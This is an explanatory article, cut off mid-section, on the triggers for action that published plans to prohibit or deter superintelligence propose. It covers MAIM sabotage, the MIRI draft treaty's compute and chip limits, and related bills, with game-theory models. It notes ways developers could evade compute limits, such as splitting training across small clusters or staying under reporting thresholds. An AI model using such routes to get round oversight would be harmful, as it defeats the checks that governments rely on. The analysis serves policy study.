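# Triggers proposed in published plans for deterring or prohibiting superintelligence development

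## What a trigger is and which plans name one

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies say they want to build it. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and legislators have published plans to stop or delay its development by treaty, national law or the threat of sabotage. Most of these plans contain a trigger, which is a stated development in AI that calls for a response such as an inspection, sanctions, a ban or an attack on a data centre.

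Two of the plans go into much more detail than the rest. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff in which states sabotage any rival that makes a bid for AI dominance. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a full draft treaty. MIRI is a nonprofit which holds that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone.

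### Why act before superintelligence exists

Both groups reject, for different reasons, the simplest rule, which would be to wait until somebody builds a superintelligence, check whether it is dangerous, and respond then.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival state does better to disable a superintelligence project before it finishes. The rival's survival is at risk if the builder loses control of the system, and also if the builder keeps control, because the builder then holds an overwhelming military advantage. The argument depends on what governments believe, since a government that thinks superintelligence is decades off, or mostly hype, has no reason to sabotage the project.

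MIRI argues that once a dangerous model exists, banning further training is no longer enough, because anyone who has the model can run it. Governments would then have to police the use of AI as well as its creation, which is far more intrusive. A model that could do AI research might also find more efficient algorithms, which would weaken any limit on hardware. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they limit the computation that goes into the model instead, as a proxy.

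An early trigger catches a lot of harmless work. The MIRI draft bans training starting at about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that caused no catastrophic harm. MIRI accepts this because it thinks a limit set too high could fail irreversibly, while one set too low would only sacrifice some benefits. Someone who thinks catastrophe is much less likely would set the limit higher.

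### The six parts of a trigger

A complete trigger has six parts: what people fear, what they measure, the level at which they act, who judges whether that level has been reached, the response, and the lifting condition (what must be true before the restriction ends). The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which the MIRI drafters cite as a precedent, shows how these parts fit together. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground above 150 kilotons, more than ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

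The United States and the Soviet Union feared larger warheads, especially ones powerful and reliable enough for a first strike, according to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a short history from the Federation of American Scientists. Neither could measure the other's warhead designs from abroad, but each could estimate a test's yield from how hard it shook the ground.

Timerbaev (2007), in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, recalls that he and his fellow negotiators had the treaty printed with the yield limit left blank, and that Nixon and Brezhnev filled it in at their summit. According to his second-hand account, which came from a former deputy of Henry Kissinger, the US military wanted 600 kilotons, Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister settled on 200, and Nixon then held out for 150. The Soviet ministries had first wanted a graduated quota, with one or two tests a year above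 a megaton (Timerbaev is unsure of the exact figures), three or four at 500 kilotons, and so on down. The delegation dropped the idea partly because verifying it would have required stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept. The cap was much easier to accept than a halt to frontier AI would be, because both sides had more or less finished developing their largest warheads.

Each government judged the other using its own seismometers and satellites (diplomats call these national technical means), and no court or inspectorate had authority over them. This caused trouble because estimates of a test's yield were imprecise. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), by the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave the US Congress technical advice, reported that officials usually put the uncertainty at a factor of 2. The true yield would lie between half and double the estimate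 in 95 cases out of 100, so an estimate of 150 kilotons could mean anything from 75 to 300.

The yield estimates were also biased. American seismologists had learned to infer yield from shaking largely at the Nevada test site, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, sits on cold, solid rock that carries the waves well, so Soviet explosions looked bigger than they were. The Reagan administration told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably broken the treaty. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed such accusations on a failure to account for the geology. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the cap, as did about the same number of American tests under the same method, which was consistent with both countries complying.

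More data of the same kind would have reduced only the random error. If *n* independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of 2, combining them lowers the factor to 2^(1/√n), or about 1.5 for three methods. A bias that all the methods share remains until someone calibrates the site with an explosion of known yield.

The treaty provided only for consultations in response to a breach. A side understanding allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, which the parties would discuss without treating them as violations. The more serious consequence was political, as doubts about measurement helped keep the US Senate from consenting to ratification. Both governments observed the cap from 1976, but the treaty entered into force only in December 1990, after they had agreed to measurements at the test sites.

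The treaty set no condition for lifting its cap. Its parties promised to keep negotiating towards an end to all testing, so they meant to replace the cap with something stricter. Plans to prohibit superintelligence, by contrast, usually start with a strict ban and give conditions for ending it.

### How the plans count computation

Most numerical AI triggers are based on the amount of computation used. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, by running large amounts of data through it. Post-training is further training after the first large run, for instance to make the model follow instructions or reason at length. Inference is running the trained model.

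A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step of arithmetic, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. NVIDIA's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which MIRI's *Summary* puts at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer hardware. Because chips differ in speed, MIRI measures the size of a cluster in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match its speed.

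Dividing a training run's total operations by the chips' speed gives how long the run takes. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so a run of 10²² FLOP takes them about a week, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about two years. Real clusters run below full speed, so actual runs would take longer. A treaty can therefore pair a cap on training with a cap on unmonitored chips, set low enough that exceeding the training cap on those chips would take impractically long.

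### The plans and what they can show

Other proposals range from legal drafts to a one-sentence statement. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, co-wrote the draft treaty *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reported that ControlAI later drafted a British bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in Parliament. In the United States, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposes a national ban, a new federal agency and prison terms of up to 20 years. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition and invites the public to sign. AI 2027, by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is instead a month-by-month story about how superintelligence might arrive.

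| Plan | Author | Date | Kind of document | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Hendrycks and colleagues | 2025 | Strategy paper | A state's bid for AI dominance, for example through fully automated AI research |
| MIRI draft treaty | Scher and colleagues | 2025 | Draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, unmonitored clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, or banned research |
| Global compute cap | Miotti and a co-author | 2023 | Draft treaty | Developing an AI system with more than a set amount of computation |
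| UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Alex Sobel, with ControlAI | 2026 | Bill | AI able to neutralise or get round the authorities, and its precursors |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar | 2026 | Bill | AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Future of Life Institute | 2025 | Public statement | Any development of superintelligence |
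| AI 2027 | Kokotajlo and co-authors | 2025 | Scenario forecast | None proposed; in the story, governments react to events such as the theft of a model |

The two treaty drafts set their main trigger at an amount of computation, which an inspector could in principle check without judging how capable a model is. The bills and the statement describe abilities, which are closer to what people fear, but someone still has to decide how to test for them.

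These documents also support different kinds of conclusion. A strategy paper can show that a state would have reason to attack a rival's project if certain assumptions hold, but it leaves open whether any government shares those assumptions. A draft treaty or bill shows how much drafters can specify. Scher and colleagues call their own thresholds guesses and leave several definitions to future annexes. They also stress that a precedent shows an arrangement is feasible without showing that it would work. A public statement is evidence of support, although its signatories may disagree about what would satisfy it. A scenario can expose a practical problem in one possible order of events, such as a response that comes after the damage, but even a plausible scenario provides very little evidence of how likely those events are.

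### Five tests of whether anyone could monitor a trigger

A government can act on a trigger only if it can tell when a rival has reached it. Five questions help identify triggers that meet this condition.

1. Can an outsider see it? A 150-kilotonne explosion announces itself. *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, a conference paper from the period, treats detecting and identifying such explosions as easy, and only the measurement of yield as contentious. A training run sends out no such signal, so outsiders have to work from chip sales, buildings, electricity use and informants.

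2. Does it show early enough to act? Seismologists measured a nuclear test after it had happened, and that was fine, because one oversized test did not decide anything and diplomats had months to complain. A warning about superintelligence has to arrive before the system is finished, with enough time left for whatever response the plan relies on. Sanctions need more notice than a cyberattack.

3. Can an observer tell it apart from permitted work? The Soviet Union also used nuclear explosions for civil engineering, and Timerbaev concedes that no one can distinguish a peaceful explosion from a military one. The 1974 treaty took about three weeks to draft and left the problem out. A second treaty, for peaceful explosions, took a year and a half and ended with foreign observers at the largest blasts. AI has the same difficulty, since the chips that train a new model can also serve an existing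 chatbot. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections partly so that states do not sabotage data centres that merely run consumer services.

4. Does it hold up as methods improve? A kiloton is the same amount of energy every year, whereas a FLOP buys more capability as algorithms get better. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year. At that rate, after three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves what once took 2.7 × 10²⁵, and a fixed cap has become 27 times looser without anyone touching it.

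5. Would rivals read it alike? The nuclear cap did worst here, despite a precise number and decades of seismology. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that verification is political as well as technical, because people who distrust a treaty or the other party demand more proof. Misreading a seismogram led to a false accusation. Under MAIM, a misreading could lead to an attack.

A trigger might do poorly on one of these and still deter. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a would-be cheat cannot exploit random measurement error, because it cannot know in advance which way the error will fall. It added that each further nuclear test above the cap raises the chance that at least one will look like a clear violation. This reassurance depends on repeated tests, whereas Scher and colleagues hold that even one superintelligence built in breach of the rules would be too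 many. A cheat would probably need several large training runs to build one, so monitors would have more than one chance to catch it. They would still have far fewer chances than seismologists, who had 200 or so explosions over which to argue about the Soviet record.

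## Strategy papers: what would provoke sabotage under mutual assured AI malfunction

With no inspectors or court under MAIM, a state that feels threatened does its own spying, decides for itself that a rival has gone too far, and carries out the response. MAIM can deter only if governments guess one another's triggers fairly well in advance, and much of the debate about it is over whether they could.

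*Superintelligence Strategy* combines deterrence with policies to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to make the United States less dependent on chips from Taiwan. Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Wang, who founded Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training models.

### Why a rival would want to stop the project

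A superintelligence project threatens rivals whether or not its builder keeps control. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that a builder in control could use superhuman scientists and engineers to field new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might find a way around its rivals' nuclear deterrents. In their example, an American promise to use the system peacefully would do little to reassure Russia. If the builder lost control, even its allies would be in danger.

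Rivals also have the means to stop such a project, at least for now. Frontier AI takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take a lot of time and effort, which a company in a race would rather spend on its models. A government that understands how vulnerable its own project would be should therefore hesitate before trying to build superintelligence.

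In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a critique from April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell whether mutual assured AI malfunction was a prediction or a recommendation. A commenter defending the paper below their article conceded the point and answered that it was both. The prediction is that states can already cripple each other's AI projects and have reasons to do so, and the recommendation is that they preserve this mutual vulnerability as the technology changes. If governments never come to see superintelligence as a threat, the prediction fails, but someone could still think they should see it that way.

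### What counts as a provocation

The broadest trigger is in *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed that presented MAIM to general readers. It urges the United States to make clear that any "destabilizing" AI project by a rival, especially one aimed at superintelligence, will provoke retaliation. This wording leaves open which projects are destabilizing. *Superintelligence Strategy* contains four narrower candidate triggers, some explicit and some implied: a bid for strategic monopoly, a state "Manhattan Project", fully automated AI research, and the hardening of data centres against attack.

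A bid for strategic monopoly is an attempt by one state to get so far ahead in AI that nobody else can resist it. This trigger concerns the gap between states, so no test of a single model could show that anyone had met it. According to the comment defending the paper, if American and Chinese systems stayed close in capability throughout, neither country would have as much reason to attack, however good the systems became. The same data centre could therefore alarm one government but not another. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models.

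A state "Manhattan Project" would be much easier to notice, since it needs a budget and probably a law. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) recounts that an advisory commission to the US Congress recommended such a programme in 2024 to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against the idea because its supporters assume that rivals will accept permanent inferiority, when they are more likely to retaliate. But a trigger based on a state project could easily miss the dangerous case, because private companies make many of the key decisions in American AI and one of them might reach superintelligence without one. A state project might also run for years without producing anything a rival need fear.

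Hendrycks and his co-authors have defended fully automated AI research more than any other proposed trigger. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls it "intelligence recursion", and Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish it from today's practice, in which AI assists human researchers. In the paper's example, one AI system does world-class research at 100 times human pace, and its owners make 10,000 copies, which together supply the labour of a million researchers. Progress is unlikely to speed up a millionfold, because the copies would duplicate each other's work and compete for the same chips to run their experiments. But even a tenfold speedup would be enough for the argument, since it would fit a decade of AI progress into a year.

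A speed-up of that size could turn a small lead into a large one. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. If the leader automates its research six months before the follower can, and progresses at ten times the normal pace, it will have made five years' worth of progress by the time the follower starts. Likewise, if a government takes three months to detect automated research and agree on a response, the leader will have made two and a half years' worth of progress in that time.

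Hardening differs from the other candidate triggers because a state can do it without improving its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. If a rival does so anyway and refuses inspections and talks, the two would take that as confirming hostile intent and justifying stronger measures. A drawback of this trigger is that it gives rivals a reason to attack during construction, because they may not be able to once the work is complete.

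Ordinary security could also provoke sabotage. AI companies have good reasons to keep out criminals and terrorists, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want models protected from theft by such groups. But Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, argues that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should want US companies to stop short of the highest standard of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into their projects and have less need to resort to missiles.

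### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder is a list of responses, ordered from mild to severe, that both sides know. David Abecassis, who also worked on the MIRI draft treaty, describes one in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). The essay gives his own views, not the institute's. His ladder starts with covert sabotage of the rival's AI project, then moves to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally broader hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. Delaney's list of what China might do extends to nuclear weapons, though he thinks each step up is much less likely than the one before.

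The ladder gives the other side several chances to back down before a war starts. It also suits an attacker who can only learn how well the milder measures work by trying them. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if talks have failed to establish what a state will tolerate, that state can use an early, limited attack to signal that its rival has crossed a line.

This fits badly with another of the paper's claims, that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. A government might hesitate to begin a project that somebody is likely to wreck, even without knowing who. But a victim who mistakes sabotage for a technical fault learns nothing about anyone's triggers, and one who recognises the sabotage but cannot identify the saboteur has nobody to negotiate with. The bottom rung could therefore slow a project down without communicating anything. For the ladder to work as signalling,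 the attacker would probably have to reveal itself and risk retaliation.

Even the lower rungs could be very dangerous for the attacker. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader considering an attack on an American AI project might therefore conclude that American dominance is the smaller risk.

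### How precise the line has to be

Wildeford and Delaney first object that MAIM has no clear red line, the usual term in deterrence theory for a trigger. In a nuclear standoff, everyone knows that launching a missile at a rival will bring a response, but AI development has no comparable event. If the United States edged towards superintelligence, China would have to pick some point at which to attack, and the United States could keep taking steps too small to justify an attack, which deterrence theorists call salami slicing. Abecassis makes the same objection and expects the boost that AI gives to AI researchers to grow smoothly.

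Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does have a line, automated research, and that deterrence does not require a precise one anyway. They accept that some thresholds are too vague to be useful, and give "AGI" as an example, presumably because people disagree so widely about what would count. But they see plenty of room for strategic ambiguity between a vacuous threshold and an exact one. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. Courts also apply words like "reasonable" that legislators deliberately leave undefined, and people still adjust their behaviour to them. Delaney adds that it is unclear exactly what Russian jets near NATO airspace would have to do to be shot down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew they never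 would be.

These examples show that a vague line can deter. They are less helpful on salami slicing, because each involves something an observer can recognise afterwards, such as a city losing power or a jet entering someone's airspace. The word "reasonable" works partly because a judge decides what it meant in each case, and MAIM has no judge. The cyber example also supports the critics' case, because if an ambiguous nuclear threat has protected the American power grid, it might protect American data centres just as well, including from the sabotage that MAIM relies on.

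Because the definition of automated research includes the word "fully", a state could also stay within the limit by keeping people in a few jobs, and still get most of the benefit. If AI did nine tenths of the research in almost no time and people took as long as before over the remaining tenth, the whole process would run about ten times as fast, which is the speed-up in the paper's own example. A shortage of chips for experiments would reduce the speed-up somewhat. An observer would do better to watch for the acceleration itself, if it could find a way to measure it.

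Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to narrow the ambiguity over time by telling each other how they would respond to particular developments. That seems plausible for governments that already take superintelligence seriously. Sharing this information would be harder if one government suspected that another was asking only to find out how far it could go.

### Whether a warning would come in time

Even a clear trigger is of little use if it leaves rivals too little time to respond. Abecassis considers automated research about as late a trigger as anyone could choose. He writes that it might proceed too quickly for a rival to identify it and respond, because the step from ordinary automated programming to a decisive weapon could be very short. Hendrycks and Khoja paraphrase this as days to weeks, although Abecassis gives no figure. They reply that most projections put the interval between automated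 research and superintelligence at months to years, and that rivals could agree on earlier triggers if it turned out to be shorter.

Abecassis doubts that moving the line back would be easy. One earlier line he suggests is the point when a model becomes capable of automating research, before anyone sets it to work. But developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do, and further training or better software around a finished model can add abilities later. A model built to write ordinary software would probably also get better at AI research. Any line early enough to be safe would therefore cover a lot of legitimate work that Hendrycks and colleagues hope to let continue. Abecassis would rather limit advanced chip production or the concentration of those chips in data centres, and accept the loss of some benefits.

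Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that another country's progress is harder to observe than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Sudden advances could catch states off guard, and an attack based on poor intelligence might hit the wrong project or come far too early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this makes conflict more likely. They reply that any race to superintelligence creates this danger, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least includes inspections and talks to reduce it.

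Poor visibility is a problem for any strategy, but MAIM depends on good visibility more than most alternatives do. A state that misjudges its rival and bombs a data centre may start a war over an ordinary AI system, whereas it could survive the same mistake if it had responded by improving its own defences. It is also unclear how a state would get the inspections it needs. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know that its rival has crossed the line, and it must know that before it can make a convincing threat.

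The problem is probably less circular than he suggests. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI companies, so a state could start with partial knowledge, use it to press for limited inspections, and then make its threats more precise. The first threats would still rest on the weakest evidence, so mistakes would be most likely at that stage.

### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

Even if a state can see the trigger in time, its threat still has to persuade the rival to stop. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in the RAND Corporation commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a government loses its superintelligence project whether it gives the project up or carries on and has it sabotaged. If the two losses are about equal, it might as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails.

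Abecassis thinks sabotage would often fail. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, so they can restart from an earlier version. The Stuxnet worm, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected about 11% of the machines it could have. In the war games about superintelligence that Abecassis has seen, the two sides commonly sabotage each other and both slow down, but neither sabotage nor physical strikes have yet halted AI development. He admits that this is a small sample, and war games mostly reflect what the players and organisers find plausible.

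MAIM starts with deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that its project will fail. Deterrence by punishment instead persuades the rival that even a successful project would leave it worse off, for example because of sanctions or a wider war. Abecassis argues that if sabotage only delays a project and the prize is lasting dominance, denial will be too weak and the threat will have to include punishment. That means relying on the top rungs of the escalation ladder, where the risk of uncontrolled escalation is greatest.

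Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. The prospect of sabotage could steer a determined rival away from automated research towards less risky methods. If the rival kept going, it would have to spend money on protection and would expose its intentions. These would be real benefits, but much less than "mutual assured malfunction". A state that has only delayed a well-protected rival project still has to decide whether to escalate.

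Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. They think MAIM lacks four of them: a clear red line, visible attacks, clear attribution and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure whether it has the other three: an ability to retaliate that survives a first strike, retaliation that succeeds, and weapons that are hard to lose control of. Hendrycks and Khoja consider much of this irrelevant because under MAIM a state acts before its rival's project is complete, as the United States has done against Iran's nuclear programme, rather than retaliating. It therefore has no first strike to survive and no attacker to identify.

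This reply deals with some of the seven features, but a state acting early must still detect the project, judge that it has gone too far, and disable it. The comparison with Iran is also less reassuring than it looks, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China, the countries with the most advanced AI, both have them.

For this reason, Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They cite Wildeford and Delaney, and a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on the risks of preventive attack. Policymakers may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them complacent about losing control of AI but less likely to attack over it. Rendall and colleagues still do not rule out an attack. The United States risked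 nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI systems were clearly improving themselves very quickly. On this view, automated research is the most provocative candidate trigger if its effects are obvious.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change. Most people in 1930 would have thought mutual assured destruction absurd, but within a few decades it was policy. That change took two atomic bombings and a long arms race, however, and the time between the first clear sign of automated research and superintelligence might be much shorter.

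### A model in which the size of the catastrophe deters nobody

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses game theory to argue that the scale of the danger may not make states cautious, although MAIM's supporters expect it to. In his model, "preemption" means deploying AGI before a rival does, and states cannot choose sabotage. The model therefore cannot test whether MAIM works, but it describes the race that MAIM is meant to prevent.

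Two identical states compete, and each cares only about its average expected payoff. The first to deploy, the leader, pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and worth *V*, of which the other state, the follower, gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state *D*. Safety improves with time spent on research, but with diminishing returns. The payoffs are:

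Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines. A state comparing the two can ignore it, and prefers to lead once the value of AGI exceeds

*V* = *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*).

Suppose deployment costs 1, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, a catastrophe costs each side 20, and the winner takes everything (*S* = 0). A state then deploys whenever AGI is worth more than 1.25, but the leader does better than if nobody deployed only when AGI is worth more than 6.25. At a value of 4, the leader expects to lose 1.8 and the follower 4, so each would rather lead, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Raising the cost of a catastrophe to 200 enlarges this region, because the upper threshold rises to 51.25 while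 the lower one stays at 1.25.

A nuclear standoff works differently because a country that can retaliate after absorbing an attack, known as a second strike, is fairly safe if it waits. Its rival does not dare to attack. Waiting then has a payoff of about zero and the loss from catastrophe counts only against attacking, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Tan finds no equivalent for AGI. If the leader's system works, it dominates the follower, which can no longer retaliate. If the system fails, the follower suffers just as much as the leader, so holding back does not protect it.

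If a state believes its system is safer than its rival's, a larger potential catastrophe gives it more reason to deploy first. In the example above, a state that rates its own system 80% safe and its rival's 75% would deploy at any value. Tan also thinks perfect monitoring would calm both sides only while each could see that the other was far from finishing. Near the end, the state that was behind might rush out an unsafe system. He proposes financial penalties for unsafe deployment and an agreement to share the gains. With these numbers, the winner would have to hand over about 44% of the gains for the leader to wait as long as the two states together would want.

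The result depends heavily on the assumption that if a state waits, its rival deploys. Tan defends this by assuming that the race is already under way. He contrasts it with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states decide at the outset whether to race, and mutual restraint is stable if the expected harm from unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Which model fits better depends on whether each government believes the other would also hold back, which depends partly on monitoring.

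To add sabotage to Tan's model, suppose that whichever state deploys first, the other can stop it with probability *q*, at no loss to itself. With *S* = 0, the leader's payoff becomes (1 − *q*)(*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D*) − *I*, and the follower's becomes −(1 − *q*)(1 − *π*)*D*. The catastrophe term again cancels out when the two are compared, so the threshold for *V* is *I* / ((1 − *q*)*π*). In the example, it rises from 1.25 to 2.5 if sabotage works half the time, to 12.5 if nine times in ten, and to 125 if 99 times in 100. Sabotage therefore deters by making the prize less likely, but it has to be very reliable to deter a state that thinks the prize is control of the world. This supports Abecassis's worry about denial. Threatening further punishment would raise the threshold more, but it would also make the standoff more dangerous.

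Tan acknowledges that his model assumes two symmetrical players, equal losses from a catastrophe and a fixed rate of learning about safety. It also assumes that states are indifferent to risk. Abecassis notes that real governments often dislike risk, and that a high chance of losing a huge investment might deter them even when the average payoff favours a gamble.

### Estimates and alternatives

Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument for the case in which the United States leads and China responds. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. Given that, he estimates a 60% chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance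 that all three would happen.

That probability is low for a plan that is supposed to keep the peace, even though it is high for something so far outside normal relations between nuclear powers. It is also sensitive to small changes in the estimates, since 80% at each step would give 51% and 50% would give under 13%. The steps also affect each other, as Delaney says, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back.

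Two of the RAND critics have since worked on alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, still sees no obvious threshold at which a state should attack, and proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in place of threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, without slowing American progress. This reverses one of MAIM's triggers, since Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to stay vulnerable and treat heavy protection as a possible provocation. If one power followed MAIM and another followed the rideout strategy, the first might see the second's precautions as preparation for a bid for dominance.

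## The MIRI draft treaty: limits on training, chips and research, and grounds for force

Under MAIM, each government has to guess what its rivals will tolerate. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would instead publish limits on computation and the number of chips, and have American and Chinese inspectors verify compliance. It would also allow the use of force, and it sets out in some detail what would justify it.

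The United States and China would run the agreement at first, and other countries would join later. The two would make up an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A staff of specialists under the Council, called the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), would track chips, check training runs and update the technical rules.

### The presumption about unauthorised training

Article I bans the development of superintelligence, which Article II defines as an AI so far beyond human cognitive performance that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition is narrower than the usual one, since an AI could outperform people at nearly every task and still lack the means to kill them all. Nobody could apply it directly, because the only conclusive test would be whether the AI actually destroyed humanity.

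The draft addresses this by having other countries presume that a developer is trying to build superintelligence if it exceeds the training limits without the CTB's authorisation. They do not have to prove that intent, even though the developer may only want a better chatbot. The presumption matters because the article that permits force applies to activities "aimed at" superintelligence.

However, the presumption covers only the limits on training. A government that discovered a warehouse of undeclared chips would have evidence that its rival had broken the agreement, but it would still have to argue that the chips were meant for developing superintelligence.

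### Limits on training and the 16-chip calculation

Anyone may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without approval. Above that, the developer's government has to report the run to the CTB before it starts, hand over the training code and give CTB staff supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The CTB can ask for copies of the model during training and can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. The draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, but the CTB may grant exemptions for things like safety tests, self-driving cars and medicine.

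Post-training has a lower ceiling, 10²³ FLOP. The drafters aim this at models that predate the agreement, and they count any further training of such a model as post-training. Many of these models are free to download, so governments could not stop people from running them but might stop people from making large changes to them.

The agreement covers any group of chips exceeding 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI compares a cluster of this size to that of a well-funded university lab. Owners may keep a larger cluster only in a declared facility that inspectors can visit.

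The drafters chose 16 partly to fit the training limits, since 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. The drafters assume that the chips reach 50% of their top speed, because chips spend much of a real training run waiting for data. They also assume 8-bit precision, a cruder number format that developers now use for some training, which makes an H100 about twice as fast and so offsets the 50% reduction.

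An 8-bit operation counts in full towards the limits, so a developer gains no extra allowance by switching to this less precise format. The drafters call a two-year training run "somewhat impractical", and others would also have plenty of time to notice it.

By the same calculation, the owner of a legal, unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s could reach the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in only 73 days. The model they started from might already exceed the main limit many times over. The drafters also leave it unclear whether several small post-training runs on one model count together. If they do not, someone could keep each run just under 10²² FLOP and never have to report anything.

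Larger clusters get there much faster, which is why the drafters want to register them first:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² (report) | Time to 10²³ (post-training ban) | Time to 10²⁴ (training ban) | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 17 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
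| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 73 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

For all but the largest clusters, each target falls at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a banned training run, or slightly before. The targets come too late for the post-training limit, which a cluster of 100 chips could break on day 12 while remaining unregistered until day 100. Article V gives countries 120 days to consolidate every covered cluster, but judging by the targets, the drafters expect the search for the smallest ones to continue long after that deadline. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that inspectors probably could not monitor clusters of 16 chips reliably.

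An evader could also divide a large training run among many small sites. The draft therefore treats chips as one cluster if they share a location, have connections totaling more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a task. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from April 2026, argues that inspections and other methods would make such an operation very hard to keep secret.

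### Why the drafters settled on 10²⁴

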